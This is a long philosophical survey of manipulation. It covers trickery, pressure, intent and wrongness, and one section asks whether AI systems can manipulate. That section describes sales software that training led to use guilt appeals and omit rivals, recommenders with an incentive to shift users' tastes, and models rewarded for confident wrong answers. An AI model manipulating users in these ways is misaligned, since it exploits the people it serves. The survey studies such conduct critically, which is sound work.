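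Joel Feinberg similarly puts ways of getting people to act on a scale of force, from outright compulsion through coercion, manipulation, persuasion and enticement to simple requests. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver hold that influence becomes manipulative when the influencer is no longer mainly trying to convince the target in good faith, and instead uses calculated pressure to get her agreement. It becomes coercive when the incentives are so strong that we could not reasonably expect any rational person to resist them.

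Cohen doubts that the amount of pressure separates manipulation from coercion. Suppose a gang member threatens to beat you up unless you hand over your shoes. Now suppose instead that a rich man who likes toying with people offers you a million dollars for them. You might find the money much harder to resist than the threat, but most people would say the gang member coerces you, while the rich man at most manipulates you.

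Not all manipulation is pressure, because the adviser in case B puts no pressure on his client when he leaves out the rival. Most of these theorists agree, and claim only that some manipulation consists of pressure. The encyclopedia entry therefore describes their view as the claim that non-coercive pressure is sufficient for manipulation but perhaps not necessary.

Pressure alone may not be sufficient for manipulation. A landlord who truthfully tells a prospective tenant that someone else wants the flat puts her under pressure, but few people would call this manipulation. Kligman and Culver could say he isn't manipulating her because he is acting in good faith, but then they need to explain what good faith requires.

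### Putting trickery and pressure together

The simplest solution is to define manipulation as either trickery or pressure. Joel Rudinow, who described Smith and the water tower, began in 1978 with a definition of this kind, which covered deception, pressure and "playing on a supposed weakness". He then decided that pressure is manipulative only when the influencer aims it at a supposed weakness that will leave the target unable to resist, so his final definition includes only deception and weakness.

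In one of his examples, which Barnhill retells, a man is about to leave for his weekly poker game when his wife sets out to seduce him. He accuses her of trying to manipulate him into staying at home, and she immediately admits it. She deceives nobody, but she is counting on a weakness. The adviser in case C may be counting on one too, if his client feels guilty easily. Case D, in which he calls every day until she gives in, fits less well, because almost anyone would get tired of the calls and it seems odd to describe that as a weakness.

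Definitions that use "or" do not explain why one word covers both trickery and pressure. Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation has "a foot in both" coercion and deception. Many real manipulators do use both, such as someone who pressures a friend by exaggerating how much other people will disapprove of her. But a definition that required both would exclude case B, which involves no pressure, and case D, which involves no deception.

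In the book *Manipulation* (2025), Noggle presents a more recent theory, the Mistake Account, which defines manipulation as influence that operates by introducing a mistake into a person's mental states or processes. On this account, trickery and pressure both cause mistakes. Trickery leads people to make mistakes in what they believe, want or feel, while pressure leads them to act akratically, or against their own better judgement. Noggle had already used this idea to join the two in *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020).

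A teenager under peer pressure, for example, may believe that smoking is worse for him than a few minutes of teasing, but smoke anyway because the teasing is happening now. This resembles temptation, which Noggle's 1996 account already covered, except that the teenager gives in for immediate relief rather than immediate pleasure.

On this theory, a manipulator who uses pressure offers a reward or imposes a penalty too small to justify giving in. If it were large enough, the target would not be making a mistake by giving in.

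### Does giving in have to be a mistake?

Case D is a difficult test for the Mistake Account. Suppose, as before, that leaving is worth 10 to the client and staying is worth 4. If putting up with more calls would reduce the value of leaving by 2, to 8, she makes a mistake if she renews just to have a quiet afternoon, and the account implies that the adviser has manipulated her. If the calls would reduce it by 7, to 3, she is right to renew, and the account implies that he has not manipulated her, although he may have made exactly the same calls.

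Cohen makes this kind of objection with a case that also appears in Barnhill's paper. A couple are discussing a family camping trip that only one of them wants. That partner calls out to the children, "Who wants to go on a camping trip?", and they cheer. The other correctly judges that it is now better to go than to disappoint them. Cohen thinks this is clearly manipulation by pressure, even though the reluctant partner has not made a mistake. Barnhill agrees that it is manipulation, but calls it manipulation of a situation rather than a person, and admits to having no single account of both.

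In another of Cohen's examples, you can't decide between two options, although one is clearly better by your own standards. A friend who wants you to choose before it is too late rushes you until, anxious and irritated, you shout that you will take the better one. Noggle could reply that this does involve a mistake, since his definition includes mistakes in mental processes and you chose the better option to escape the pressure, not because it was better. That reply does not help with the camping trip, where the reluctant partner is responding to a good reason. The debate is continuing, and De Marco and Davies announced an exchange between Noggle and Cohen for September 2026 in *Journal of Practical Ethics new content alert*.

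One defence of the Mistake Account in case D appeals to what the adviser is trying to do. Noggle's 1996 definition concerned attempts, so if the adviser expects his client to give in against her better judgement, he is trying to manipulate her, even if she turns out to have a good reason to give in. But he may only want her to renew and have no view about how she will decide.

A better reply is that giving in is rarely as sensible as it seems. The client could probably block his number. If blocking it would reduce the value of leaving by only 1, to 9, she makes a mistake by renewing, even if listening to all the calls would reduce it by 7. Nagging often works because people are too worn down to consider such alternatives or act on them. Michael Cholbi has suggested that resisting temptation can deplete people until they form intentions that do not reflect their considered values. If willpower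 works like that, daily calls are a good way to produce the kind of mistake Noggle describes.

When the client really has no better way to stop the calls, Noggle's defenders can say that the adviser has wronged her without manipulating her. Noggle's 1996 paper sets aside cases in which someone changes the victim's circumstances instead of acting directly on her mind, and compares the two to herding cattle and riding a horse. On this view, the adviser has herded his client into renewing. We could call that harassment, which may be as bad as manipulation or worse.

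This answer is reasonable for the adviser but less convincing for the child who nags his parents for an ice cream. They cannot cut off contact with him, and the ice cream is cheap. A parent who buys it to get a peaceful afternoon has probably made a good decision, but many people would still say that the child manipulated the parent. To call the decision a mistake, Noggle's defenders would have to identify something the parent overlooked, such as the likelihood that the child will nag again tomorrow because it worked today.

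## Whether manipulation requires intent, and whether AI systems can manipulate

Noggle's 1996 definition requires a manipulator to intend that the other person make a mistake. A small child who nags his parents for an ice cream is probably too young to intend this, so under the definition young children may be unable to manipulate anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry raises the same worry about adults whose manipulativeness is a habit or part of a personality disorder. This may make them less blameworthy, but it would be strange to conclude that they cannot manipulate people.

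### Manipulating without meaning to

Jongepier and Klenk distinguish two requirements about intent. The general requirement is that manipulators must be able to form intentions and act on them. The specific requirement is that they must intend something in particular, such as making the target believe something false. A child trying to get an ice cream meets the general requirement, but perhaps not the specific one.

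The philosopher Kate Manne describes a woman called Joan who gives extravagant gifts to relatives she thinks pay her too little attention. In Manne's account, the gifts are a manipulative attempt to make the relatives feel guilty, but Joan does not consciously intend this. Manne adds that people can behave manipulatively even while consciously intending not to. Those who think manipulation requires a conscious intention can deny that Joan is manipulating anyone. They could instead say that she has the intention and hides it from herself, but then even the manipulator may be unable to tell whether she meets the requirement.

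Marcia Baron's position (2014) is more moderate. She holds that manipulation requires only "a combination of intent and recklessness". The manipulator aims to get the other person to do what he wants and is reckless about how he does it, but he need not be aware that he has this aim. Baron's account fits the adviser in case D, who calls his client every day. He can count as manipulating her even if he has no view about whether she will renew from exhaustion or on reflection.

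Baron still thinks that manipulators must have some intention. She imagines someone apologising for manipulating you and adding that he didn't mean to, didn't realise he was doing it, and would never have done it if he had known. She suggests that the apology sounds odd because it implies that manipulation can be unintentional. But Joan could sincerely say most of this, so anyone who accepts Manne's description of her should find the apology less odd than Baron does.

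### Indifference to reasons

Klenk turns a similar idea into a definition. On his account, someone aims to manipulate a target if and only if:

1. He aims to get her to do, think or feel something by a certain method.
2. He disregards whether that method reveals to her any reasons she may have for doing, thinking or feeling it.

The second condition concerns the method of influence, and it can be met even when the target has good reasons to comply. Parents may know that a child has excellent reasons to go to bed and still use whatever gets him there fastest. Klenk counts this as manipulation, though he suspects that it is often permissible. *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (Klenk, 2022) compares manipulation to "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. Unlike a liar, who wants you to believe something false, a bullshitter does not care whether what he says is true.

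Klenk suggests testing for indifference by asking what the influencer would have done if the influence had revealed no reasons to the person influenced. The meditation app Headspace, for example, sends its users messages about being mindful. On this account, the messages are manipulative if the app's designers would have sent them to keep people using the app even if the messages revealed no reasons to be mindful.

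Klenk originally called this kind of influence "careless". In *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024), he renames it "indifferent" because a schemer like Iago plans with great care.

An obvious objection is that the definition covers too much. A candidate who dresses smartly for an interview usually wants to make a good impression, whether or not his clothes reveal a reason to hire him. Most sellers are not trying to show buyers reasons to buy either. Klenk even allows that the definition may include some coercion, though elsewhere he and Jongepier suggest that it does not, since a robber cares whether his victim recognises a good reason to hand over the money.

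Klenk replies that "manipulative" need not be a criticism, so the candidate and the seller can be manipulating people harmlessly. But then we learn much less about a product from hearing that it is manipulative. Jongepier and Klenk mention the possibility of counting indifference as manipulation only where the influencer owes the target some care. That would include an adviser and leave out the candidate, but it might also leave out a swindler who has never met his victim, unless everybody owes everybody such care.

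### What to say about case G

Some philosophers call cases like G, where software learns its tactics without anyone asking for them, "emergent" manipulation. Klenk thinks it may be a much greater threat than people who deliberately use AI to manipulate others. Klenk also points out that it is hard to classify under the trickery account, because there may be no relevant intention.

One response is to drop the requirement of intent, but this risks counting the accidental influence people often have on one another as manipulation. *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*, by Pepp and co-authors, who also wrote "Manipulative Machines" (2022), describes a man called Daniel. Another person's behaviour floods him with a desire to get drunk and relive the early excitement of a former relationship. This influence bypasses his rational decision-making, but the other person has not manipulated him. The philosophers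 are optimistic that they can revise the intention-free view to exclude Daniel's case while still counting algorithms as manipulative.

Klenk excludes accidental influence by looking at an influence's function. A subscription that is easy to start and hard to cancel has the function of keeping customers, which explains the design even if we cannot trace it to any one person's intention. YouTube's recommender system has the function of keeping people watching. In case G, training kept the appeal to guilt because it raised renewals, not because it revealed reasons. The appeal's effect on the client is therefore no accident, and on Klenk's account the software manipulates her.

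This argument would also count the software as manipulating the client if training had instead produced the accurate reasons in case A, because training would have kept them for the same cause. Klenk acknowledges that avoiding an overly broad classification of generative AI systems as manipulative "remains a key challenge".

He once suspected that machines could hardly avoid manipulating people, because most of them could not understand causes, let alone reasons. Current language models can explain both, so this concern largely no longer applies. But a system that can explain reasons may still use words for another purpose. On his account, whether it manipulates depends on why training favoured those words. Suppose the company rewarded a renewal only if the client had seen every rival's price and still judged that renewing was best. Training would then have favoured the software's habits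 partly because they revealed reasons to the client.

Others may say that software cannot manipulate because it has no intentions, and look for a person who has them. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) argues that an AI system can have an intention to manipulate based on its designer's intention, which we can learn from evidence such as the product's stated purpose. Its example is Replika, a companion app with which users can, according to its description, "form an actual emotional connection". This approach works well when a company instructs its software to steer people. As the paper accepts, intention becomes more complicated when a deep learning system acts independently of its designer, as happens in case G.

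One compromise is to reserve the strict sense of "manipulation" for beings with intentions and apply the word more loosely to software. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry attributes a view of this kind to Pepp and co-authors, and reports that Sven Nyholm prefers the term "manipulation-like" influence. The compromise respects the ordinary use of the word, but it leaves open whether the client in case G has the same complaint as the client in cases B and C. If she does, the compromise settles little more than which word to use.

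The entry's remaining suggestion is that software manipulates when, and because, its designer took too little care to prevent it. The company in case G was careless, since it should have expected that rewarding only renewals would lead to some unpleasant methods. But suppose two companies release identical programs, one after careful tests that failed to reveal the problem and the other after no tests. Only the second company was careless, yet both sets of clients hear the same words and make the same mistakes. Carelessness therefore seems more useful for deciding whom to blame than for deciding whether manipulation took place.

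In his 2022 paper, Klenk focuses on the target of manipulation. He imagines a version of *Othello* in which Iago turns out to be a cyborg. Othello's beliefs still seem flawed in the same way, so Klenk concludes that a person can be manipulated by technology even if it has no intentions. He proposes that behaviour is manipulated if and only if an injustice explains it "in the relevant sense". On this account, if a bad dream had made Othello suspect his wife, his behaviour would have been tragic but not manipulated.

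Much depends on what "in the relevant sense" means. Someone who joins a march against a wrongful conviction acts because of an injustice, but nobody has manipulated her. Still, it helps to separate what happened to the client from what the software is, because the client can complain that she was misled about her options without first proving that the software has a mind.

### Incentives

Computer scientists need criteria they can apply to a system during training or testing. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) describe four axes along which definitions of manipulation differ: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They do not combine these into a definition of their own, because each is hard to measure and leaves something out.

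A system has an incentive to do something, in their sense, if doing it increases the reward it receives during training. For example, a recommender that chooses posts for a user over two weeks could show her what she already likes, or angrier posts that she likes less at first but that change her tastes. The table gives her average clicks per post.

| What the recommender does | First week | Second week | Total |
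|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves her tastes alone | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Shifts her tastes | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

If the developers reward total clicks, the system has an incentive to change the user's tastes, because doing so yields 1.2 clicks instead of 1.0. If they judge each week's choice only by that week's clicks, it has no such incentive. It leaves her tastes alone because 0.5 is more than 0.4 in the first week, so it never reaches the 0.8. Neither system has to reason about the user, since training could try both policies on many people and keep the one that scores better.

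Researchers represent such incentives with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. A diagram has decision nodes for the system's choices, structure nodes for relevant facts about the world, and utility nodes for what training rewards. In this example, an arrow runs from the first week's posts to the user's tastes in the second week, and another from those tastes to the second week's clicks. Everitt and co-authors, whose definition Carroll and colleagues use, say that a system has an "instrumental control incentive" over something if a path runs from the system's decisions, through that thing, to its utility. When the developers reward total clicks, such a path runs through the user's tastes. When they judge the first week's choice only by the first week's clicks, the choice still affects her tastes, but her tastes don't affect the reward for that choice.

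The path in the diagram shows that her tastes affect the reward, but not which changes in them would increase it. With 0.4 clicks in the first week, shifting her tastes produces more clicks than leaving them alone only if the second week brings more than 0.6. If the second week brought only 0.5, the total would be 0.9 and the system would do better to leave her tastes alone, but the diagram would be the same.

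Developers can try to remove an incentive, for example by penalising influence on the user. In this example, a penalty of more than 0.2 would be enough. They can also hide the incentive by having the system calculate as if its posts had no effect on her tastes. It would then predict that the angrier posts would earn 0.4 and then 0.5, and would choose the other posts.

Rewarding short-term results does not fully protect against manipulation. Carroll and colleagues point out that clickbait and angry posts can produce such results immediately. A company may also create a long-term incentive without meaning to. If it tests several recommenders that optimize for weekly results and keeps whichever earns the most over a year, it may select one that happens to change people's tastes in profitable ways.

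An incentive is neither sufficient nor necessary for manipulation. A system with an incentive to manipulate may have too little data or training to discover a tactic that works. A language model may also learn manipulative behaviour by imitating the novels and web pages in its training text, even if nothing rewards that behaviour for its effect on people. Later training can add an incentive. When developers reward answers that human raters approve of, raters may approve a wrong answer because its tone is confident. The right diagram is also hard to draw, because it may be unclear how to separate a person's beliefs from her preferences.

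### Intent

Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They add that intent in this sense implies nothing about the system's moral status and does not excuse its designers. The definition is meant to exclude accidents. A system that tries actions at random while learning might once hide a cheaper rival product from a customer. This could be covert, harmful and rewarded, but a single random act hardly seems to be manipulation.

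Deciding what counts as planning is difficult. Henry Ashton, one of the paper's four authors, had earlier proposed a definition based on criminal law. A system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe whether the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. Foresight is hard to establish in a language model because any representation of the world it has is implicit in its internal numbers. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) reports that there was still no agreed definition, and that a standard textbook's authors called the attempt to formalise intention "the road to hell".

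Some definitions of intention do not require planning. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) applies the legal philosopher Antony Duff's account to systems that learn which actions are rewarded without predicting their consequences. On Duff's account, a person acts intending a result if she wants it, believes that her action might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. A system rewarded for a result could be said to want it. If training makes an action more frequent because the action tends to produce the result, that could stand in for the belief, though the paper concedes that this may stretch "belief" too far. In case G, the argument would at most show that the software intends renewals. Most accounts of manipulation would also need the software to intend the client to feel guilty, which the argument would not show.

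A test by Ward and co-authors covers what an agent intends as a means as well as what it intends as an end. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) explains that, under this test, an agent intends an outcome if that outcome is the reason it chose its policy over an alternative. We can check this by asking whether the agent would have chosen differently if the outcome had been guaranteed either way.

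Suppose the user's tastes were going to shift whatever the recommender did. It could then show her what she likes now, earning 0.5 in the first week, and still earn 0.8 in the second. That total of 1.3 beats the 1.2 it gets by causing the shift itself. The recommender would no longer gain by showing the angrier posts in the first week, so by this test it intended to change her tastes.

Now suppose the angrier posts earned 0.6 in the first week, and a system that was rewarded week by week showed them for that reason. It would show them even if the shift were guaranteed. Her tastes change just as much, but this time the change is a side effect.

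The same test suggests that the software in case G intends the client's guilt. If she were going to feel guilty anyway, the appeal to guilt would achieve nothing, and the software could give her accurate reasons instead. A finished program may go on making the appeal after it has become pointless, so we have to ask what training would have produced if guilt had been guaranteed throughout. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* itself looks for intent in the design, and counts an outcome as intended if the algorithm is structured as it is in order to cause that outcome. The company's software is built to produce renewals, so by that standard the guilt may not be intended.

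A system can pass Ward's test without being aware of anything, and critics could therefore reply that none of this is intent in the ordinary sense. Joan is not aware of her intention either, so anyone who accepts that she manipulates her relatives needs some other reason to exclude the software.

### Covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues define covertness as the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change her behaviour, beliefs or preferences, and they think it is probably necessary for manipulation. When she is aware of the influence, they call it persuasion if she accepts it and coercion if she does not. If covertness is necessary, the software's omission of the rival in case G could be manipulation but its open appeal to guilt could not, as on the hidden-influence account.

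Whether influence is covert also depends on which facts the person has to know. The client might know that she is talking to software but not that its developers rewarded it only for renewals, or she might know that too and still not recognise its tactics. Asking her is an unreliable way to find out, because people are often wrong about how a system works, and asking whether it influenced them may prompt them to say yes. Even the designers may not understand what the system has learned.

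Harm, like a threat, has to be judged against a baseline. Richens and co-authors define an action as harming someone if she would have been better off overall without it. To apply this definition to a recommender, we have to say what would have happened without it. The user might have seen random posts, the newest posts or a competitor's selection, or she might have used no platform at all. Treating any change from her starting point as harmful would be no better, since people change anyway and often benefit. For example, a program that chooses mathematics exercises is supposed to change what its students believe.

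Some researchers try to estimate a person's "natural shifts", meaning how she would have changed without the system. Others specify a "delicate state", the parts of a person, such as her moods or beliefs, that a system should have no incentive to change. Both approaches require judgements about which influences are acceptable. For example, a user's natural shift is not obviously a good standard if she would have become more politically extreme without the recommender.

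Carroll and colleagues suggest asking users what they want, for example how much time they would like to spend on a platform next month. This relies less on other people's views of what is good for users, though a company has an obvious incentive to ignore some of the answers. The company could also ask users afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. But if the recommender has made someone enjoy angry posts, they will already enjoy those posts when asked whether they approve of the change.

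## Whether manipulation can be defined, and when it is wrong

Carroll and colleagues do not combine their four axes into a definition. Some philosophers think no combination of features could define manipulation, because the influences people call "manipulation" share no single set of features.

### Features without a formula

Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that the term "manipulation" has "combinatorial vagueness". Ackerman connects it with deceptiveness, pressure, shrewdness, unethical conduct, playing on non-rational impulses and inhibiting rational deliberation, among other things. None of these is necessary or sufficient for manipulation. For example, case B (the omitted rival) involves no pressure, and case D (the daily calls) involves no deception.

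In *The Concept and Ethics of Manipulation*, Cohen (2025) develops a similar idea into a theory. He treats manipulation as a cluster concept, meaning that influences resemble its clearest examples more or less closely, with no sharp boundary. The cluster is unified by the metaphor of a manipulator operating a person as if she were a machine, which Cohen calls "mechanification". How well the metaphor fits depends on features such as the six in the table below, which gives rough scores for two of the adviser cases, from 0 (absent) to 2 (strong).

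| Feature | B: omits the rival | D: calls every day |
|---|---|---|
| He intends to influence her as one would operate a machine | 2 | 2 |
| He gets into her head | 1 | 0 |
| He exploits her psychological vulnerabilities | 1 | 1 |
| The influence is not transparent | 2 | 0 |
| It has effects on her that she does not want | 1 | 2 |
| It differs from what we would expect in the situation | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 9 | 7 |

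Case B scores only 1 for unwanted effects because the rival might have been worse. Case D scores 0 for getting into the client's head because daily calls would wear down almost anyone, so the adviser does not need to understand her.

The idea of a cluster doesn't determine how much each feature should count. With equal weights, B looks more manipulative than D, but someone who ignores transparency and counts unwanted effects twice gets 8 for B and 9 for D.

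This matters little if the aim is to explain how people use the word. The theory explains why people can call both cases manipulation and hesitate over the interview candidate's clothes. But it is a problem for anyone who needs a yes-or-no answer, such as a judge applying a ban or an engineer whose software has to flag conversations. If the threshold were 8, B would pass it and D would not under equal weights, while both would pass under the other weights. Two people could therefore agree about everything the adviser did but disagree about whether he broke the rule. A regulator could settle the matter by fixing the weights and the threshold, much as legislators set a speed limit. The regulator would be deciding which mistakes to risk, and no study of the word "manipulation" could show that the choice was right.

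It is also unclear whether Cohen has given up on definitions. He calls the metaphor of mechanification "constitutive of the concept of manipulation", which sounds like a necessary condition. He can answer that a metaphor fits more or less well, and that we judge how well by looking at the features. But then the metaphor is little help in hard cases. When the adviser in case C makes his client feel guilty, people who think he is manipulating her will say he is pressing a button, and people who disagree will say he is appealing to her conscience.

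Gregory Whitfield's *On the concept of political manipulation* (2020) defends the search for necessary and sufficient conditions for manipulation, which some others have given up on. He defends it partly because liberal thinkers since Locke and Mill have concentrated on coercion and paid much less attention to other ways of undermining people's agency.

### Doing without a definition

Other theorists doubt that we need a precise definition, whether or not one is possible. Sunstein, who proposes a legal right against some forms of manipulation, accepts in *Defining Manipulation* (2025) that there is no single definition. He uses an approximate definition, under which manipulation is influence that does not respect the victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice.

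Anne Barnhill, who had earlier proposed her own definition of manipulation, argues in a 2022 chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* that applying such definitions may not be the best way for philosophers to help. She gives the example of Barack Obama's 2012 presidential campaign, which built a database of people who might vote for him and the issues they cared about most, then sent them information about his positions on those issues. If everything in the messages was true, this was not psychological manipulation on Faden and Beauchamp's account, because the messages worked by improving people's understanding. To apply Sunstein's account, we would have to know whether the voters should have reflected on a wider range of Obama's policies, and to apply Noggle's trickery account, how well informed a voter ought to be.

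Barnhill thinks such questions matter, but sees little value in also deciding whether the campaign was "really" manipulative. Philosophers are unlikely to agree on one account of manipulation, so their verdicts could confuse public debate. A definition could also lead people to ignore something objectionable. If manipulation had to be covert, a political advertisement that openly stoked racist fears would not qualify, and people might stop discussing it even though those who called it manipulative had noticed a real problem.

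When someone complains of manipulation, Barnhill recommends finding out what prompted the complaint. Was the influence covert, false or misleading? Did it play on a weakness? Did it arouse an inappropriate emotion, and if so, who considers it inappropriate? Did it fail to engage people in reflection when the situation called for it? Some complaints are about a whole system. If fake accounts make a candidate more popular by making her seem popular, they may distort public opinion even if no individual voter has been badly misled.

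This is good advice for someone who can discuss each case at length. It is less helpful when a law or contract contains the word "manipulation", because someone then has to decide whether the word applies. A list of questions can also be incomplete. Barnhill's list has no question specifically about pressure, so the daily calls in case D fit most easily under its catch-all questions about whether the influence undermines practical reasoning or self-control in some other way.

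### Is manipulation always wrong?

If manipulation were defined as wrongful influence, as some people define murder as wrongful homicide, it would always be wrong. Allen Wood objects that such "moralised" definitions make words less useful in moral argument. When we criticise an adviser for manipulating his client, we want to point to a fact about his conduct that gives us a reason to condemn it. If "manipulated" already means "wrongly influenced", saying that he manipulated his client condemns him without giving that reason.

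Wood's objection applies to definitions that mention wrongness itself. Noggle points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that a definition can help explain why people disapprove of manipulation without mentioning wrongness, for instance by linking manipulation to deception, which we have separate reasons to think is bad.

Manipulation could also be wrong in every case without being wrong by definition. Noggle distinguishes several views using a story in which Irving, an interrogator, manipulates Tonya into revealing where she has hidden a bomb.

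| View | Does Irving act wrongly overall? | Should he prefer an honest method that works equally well? |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation is always wrong, whatever the consequences ("absolutely" wrong) | Yes | Yes |
| It always counts against an act, but other considerations can outweigh it ("pro tanto" wrong) | No, because he saves many lives | Yes |
| We should presume that it is wrong, but the presumption sometimes fails ("prima facie" wrong) | No, if the presumption fails here | No, if the presumption fails here |

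Few philosophers accept the absolute view, which resembles Kant's position that lying is always wrong. Marcia Baron defends a view that combines the other two. A footballer who tricks an opponent with a feint does nothing wrong at all, so the presumption that manipulation is wrong fails in that case. Irving may have done something that counts against him, but the lives he saved outweigh it.

Cohen rejects even the presumption that manipulation is wrong. He writes that it is "not even typically bad" and only seems so because the most extreme examples are bad. He describes it as a "lubricant" for social frictions, which people also use to get along with one another. On his account, someone who uses non-rational influence to calm another person's insecurities, so that they can talk more easily, is manipulating that person.

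In a forthcoming paper, *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, Cohen also argues that manipulation is not pro tanto wrong, because no relevant wrong-making feature is present in every case. Some cases involve no deception, for example, and others involve no exploitation or disrespect for autonomy. This does not quite establish the conclusion, because every case might still have at least one such feature, just as every crime breaks some law, though not all crimes break the same one. Cohen needs cases that have no objectionable feature, and putting a nervous person at ease looks like one. But somebody who uses "manipulation" as a criticism will probably say that this is just kindness. People therefore disagree about whether manipulation is typically bad partly because they disagree about what counts as manipulation.

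### Harm and autonomy

Even if much manipulation is harmless, some of it is plainly wrong. Harm seems to make manipulation worse, but not to fully explain why it is wrong. Manipulators often harm their targets, and manipulation within a relationship can lead to subordination or abuse. But suppose that the rival in case B is so unreliable that the client is better off staying. If harm were the only thing wrong with manipulation, she would have no complaint about the omission. Most people would think she still has one, just as they think a nudge can be open to criticism even when it benefits people.

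In *Evaluating Manipulation*, Sunstein (2025) gives a broader explanation of why manipulation is wrong, based on welfare, alongside one based on agency and dignity. The welfare explanation is that manipulation replaces people's choices about their own lives with those of an outsider, who usually knows less about those lives. This is a good reason to distrust even well-meaning manipulators, but it does not explain what is wrong with manipulation when the outsider does know better.

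A common answer is that manipulation interferes with the target's autonomy, meaning her ability to govern her own life. Noggle tests this with another version of the story. Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into staying away. He seems to be supporting her autonomy, yet it would have been better if he had found another way. Defenders of this answer can say that he undermined her autonomy briefly and protected it in the long run, which would account for both judgements. People who think it is wrong to trade someone's autonomy now for more of it later will not accept that he was justified.

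In a 2005 paper, Sarah Buss argues that manipulation does not take away the target's ability to choose, and usually depends on it. She also denies that an autonomous person would rationally reject all manipulation, since manipulation and deception are common and sometimes valuable. Her main example is romantic love, which may need a good deal of manipulation to get started.

One reply is that autonomy requires more than making choices. The client in case B makes her own choice, but not knowing about the rival makes her less able to get what she wants, such as a good service at a low price. As for romance, defenders can say that manipulation isn't wrongful if an autonomous person would welcome it.

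The reply about the client is plausible, but it does not identify what the adviser did wrong. If he had never heard of the rival himself, she would be just as ill-informed and just as likely to overpay, but she would have much less reason to resent him. A full explanation apparently has to include his attitude towards her.

### Treating people as tools

Claudia Mills describes this attitude by saying that a manipulator is interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers". Gorin's manipulator, who cares only whether a reason works, has the same attitude. Kant's principle that we must respect people as rational agents would explain why this attitude is wrong. But Kant's idea of rational agency is so intellectual that respecting it might rule out all appeals to emotion, including a plea to imagine how someone else feels.

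Renzo's more specific version, in a 2025 paper, is that manipulators take over the target's capacity to act for reasons and turn it against her to achieve their ends. This separates case A from case B. Both advisers want the client's reasoning to end in a renewal, but only the adviser in case B tries to get the renewal by making that reasoning go wrong.

Irving's efforts to keep Tonya away from her abusive partner look like a counterexample, because they serve her own goal. Renzo answers that a paternalistic manipulator still imposes a goal of his own, which is that the target achieve hers, and does not leave her free to choose whether and how to pursue it.

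In *Manipulation and Respect for Persons* (2025), Cohen accepts that manipulators treat people as if they were machines but denies that this has to be disrespectful. He argues that it need not be in play, and that politeness and protecting privacy often call for manipulation. For example, a dinner host might quietly steer the conversation away from one guest's divorce. That shows respect for the divorced guest. A follower of Kant could reply that the host is manipulating the other guests, and that the question is whether he respects *them*. Perhaps he does, if they would thank him afterwards for saving them from a blunder.

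### Is the wrong always something else?

Sophie Gibert (2023) holds that manipulation is wrong only when, and because, it infringes some other right the target has against interference, not because it is manipulation. Parmer (2024) quotes and criticises this "Reductive View" in *Manipulation in Work and Play*.

Gibert supports this with cases in which one person worsens another person's reasoning but seems to do nothing wrong. A saleswoman shows a customer expensive suits first so that he will pay more for a tie. A basketball player mocks her opponent for playing safe, hoping that the opponent will take foolish risks. A negotiator plays on the other side's ego. In contrast, a negotiator wrongs a man by bringing up sensitive information about him so that he is too ashamed to bargain well, presumably because the man has a right to privacy.

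Parmer replies that many of these tactics are controversial. American football, for instance, has penalties for "unsportsmanlike conduct". Even if the tactics are permissible, manipulation could still be wrong by default, meaning it needs a special justification. Knocking someone out is wrong by default, but boxers may do it because both have entered a contest whose rules allow it. They keep their other rights, such as the right not to be robbed in the changing room. Similarly, a negotiator might give up the right not to be manipulated but keep the right to privacy.

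Parmer also doubts that Gibert can find the necessary rights without inventing them as needed. In one example, Molly wants to date Tom, who is not tall. She tells him truthfully that her friend Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping he will wrongly conclude that Sue is not interested in him. Gibert suggests that Molly infringes Tom's right not to be misled. Parmer finds it hard to see how a theory could include that right but leave out a right not to be manipulated.

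The adviser cases support Parmer's worry. The client could appeal to the same right as Tom in case B, and to a right to be left alone in case D. But it is hard to name a right that the open guilt trip in case C infringes. Gibert could say that the adviser does nothing wrong, or that people have a right not to have their guilt exploited, but such a right is close to a right against manipulation.

Patricia Greenspan's suggestion is more promising for case C. She thinks manipulation, when wrong, violates the terms of the relationship between the two people. A close friend may be entitled to say how hurt he would be if you left, but a paid adviser usually is not, because the client hired him to look after her interests.

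### What this means for labelling

How many cases of manipulation people find depends partly on whether they treat it as wrong by definition, usually wrong or mostly harmless. The evolutionary psychologist David Buss and his colleagues use "manipulation" to mean roughly the same as "influence". That can suit research on how people affect one another's behaviour, but finding many cases of manipulation in this sense is not evidence that anyone has been mistreated.

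Suppose a company labels 1,000 conversations between its sales software and its customers. Under a broad, neutral definition, 300 might contain manipulation, mostly compliments and reassurance, and someone would still have to decide which of the 300 were objectionable. Under a moralised definition there might be only 20, but the labellers would have to judge whether the software's conduct was wrong before applying the label. Labellers with different views about sales talk could then produce different totals, even if they agreed about what the software had done.

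Ackerman's list has a related problem because it includes unethical conduct as a feature. If a labeller counts a conversation as manipulative partly because the software behaved unethically, the company cannot use the label as independent evidence of unethical behaviour.

The labellers could instead record more neutral features, such as omissions, appeals to guilt and repeated requests, and leave the moral judgement to somebody else. This would make their work easier to check, but choosing which features to record would still involve moral judgement. Whoever chooses will probably pick appeals to guilt over polite greetings because guilt trips seem more likely to be wrong.

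## Control over time: thought reform, coercive control and the BITE model

A labeller who checked each conversation separately for omissions, appeals to guilt and repeated requests would find little to mark in case F. Over two years, the adviser cuts his client off from her family's advice, and he monitors her spending. In any one week, he might only do things that a good adviser might also do, such as remark that her brother doesn't understand contracts like hers or ask for a bank statement so that he can advise her properly.

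A definition of manipulation or coercion that applies to one act at a time can therefore fail to cover his conduct. He doesn't have to threaten his client or hide anything from her, and showing him a bank statement may not be a mistake on her part.

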